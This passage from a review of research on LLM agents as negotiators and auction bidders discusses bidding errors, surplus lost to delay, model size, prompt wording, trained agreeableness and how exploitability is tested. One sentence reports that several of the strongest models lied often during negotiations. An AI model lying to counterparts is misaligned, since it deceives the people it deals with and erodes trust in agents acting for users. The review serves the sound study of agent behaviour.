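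Raising one's own bid is not a reliable sign of poor reasoning in these auctions. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. The paper also lists this behavior as a failure that never occurs in the programs, but its figures show that the programs were raising their own bids in 59% to 67% of the bids they made, partly because an auction ends only when every bidder passes in the same round.

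All seven models ran with low reasoning effort, so higher effort might have removed some of the errors. The programs also received exact data, while the models had to follow the game through text. Beating the models does not show that the programs are robust, since a player who knew their fixed rules might easily exploit them.

A high agreement rate can also hide losses that occur without an adversary. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents agreed on 98.9% of supply contracts, close to the 100% that theory predicts. But they took about three rounds instead of the predicted 1.25, and after the cost of delay they kept only 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in theory. More capable models did better, realising more of the surplus and signing fewer contracts that left them worse off.

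### Lack of skill and other explanations

Many of the errors come from a lack of skill. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. But general ability doesn't guarantee bargaining skill. A trained model with 30 billion parameters outscored much larger ones in the cologne sales, and models can form accurate beliefs about a counterpart without using them. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), even frontier models fixate on the bids they already have instead of investigating other buyers, which leaves a major source of bargaining power unused.

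Unclear instructions could also cause some failures. Müller and Müller did not tell the models to check their money before bidding, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues deliberately did little to tune their prompts. A buyer told only to stay within a budget may treat any price below it as good enough. Running the same negotiations again with the missing instruction added would test this. If the error disappears, the prompt caused it, although a model that needs a reminder for every such case would still be risky to use. The test software can matter too. Albayaydh and Zhao cite a study that tried to reproduce the six-party negotiations about projects such as an airport and found that the results could depend on the choice of model and the configuration.

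Trained agreeableness could explain the reports that agents concede too much, but it does not fit all the evidence. GPT-5 took more than half of the surplus against students in the property case, and several of the strongest models lied often. Both findings are hard to explain if agreeableness is the main influence on how models negotiate, though it may still affect their behavior under pressure.

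Some of the hostile counterparts may also be unrealistic. GPT-5.4 rarely reached a deal with the seller that refused almost everything, but a real seller who behaved that way would sell very little. Testing an agent against such a seller can show whether it keeps to its budget or misses a deal, but not that it is exploitable, because the seller gains nothing when the talks fail.

A counterpart trained to earn as much as possible against a fixed agent would avoid this problem, since it keeps only the tactics that increase its earnings. Running the same test on several generations of models would show whether exploitability falls as average results improve. Studies comparing stronger and weaker models have mostly measured average results, so the evidence that models are becoming better negotiators is much stronger than the evidence that they are becoming harder to exploit.

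The evidence also lags behind the models. The newest models with detailed results, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already appeared in tests that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. New benchmarks such as *TradeWar* (2026), a simplified simulation of trade negotiations, continue to appear, but it is unclear whether anyone has published a negotiation test of a model released since mid-2026.
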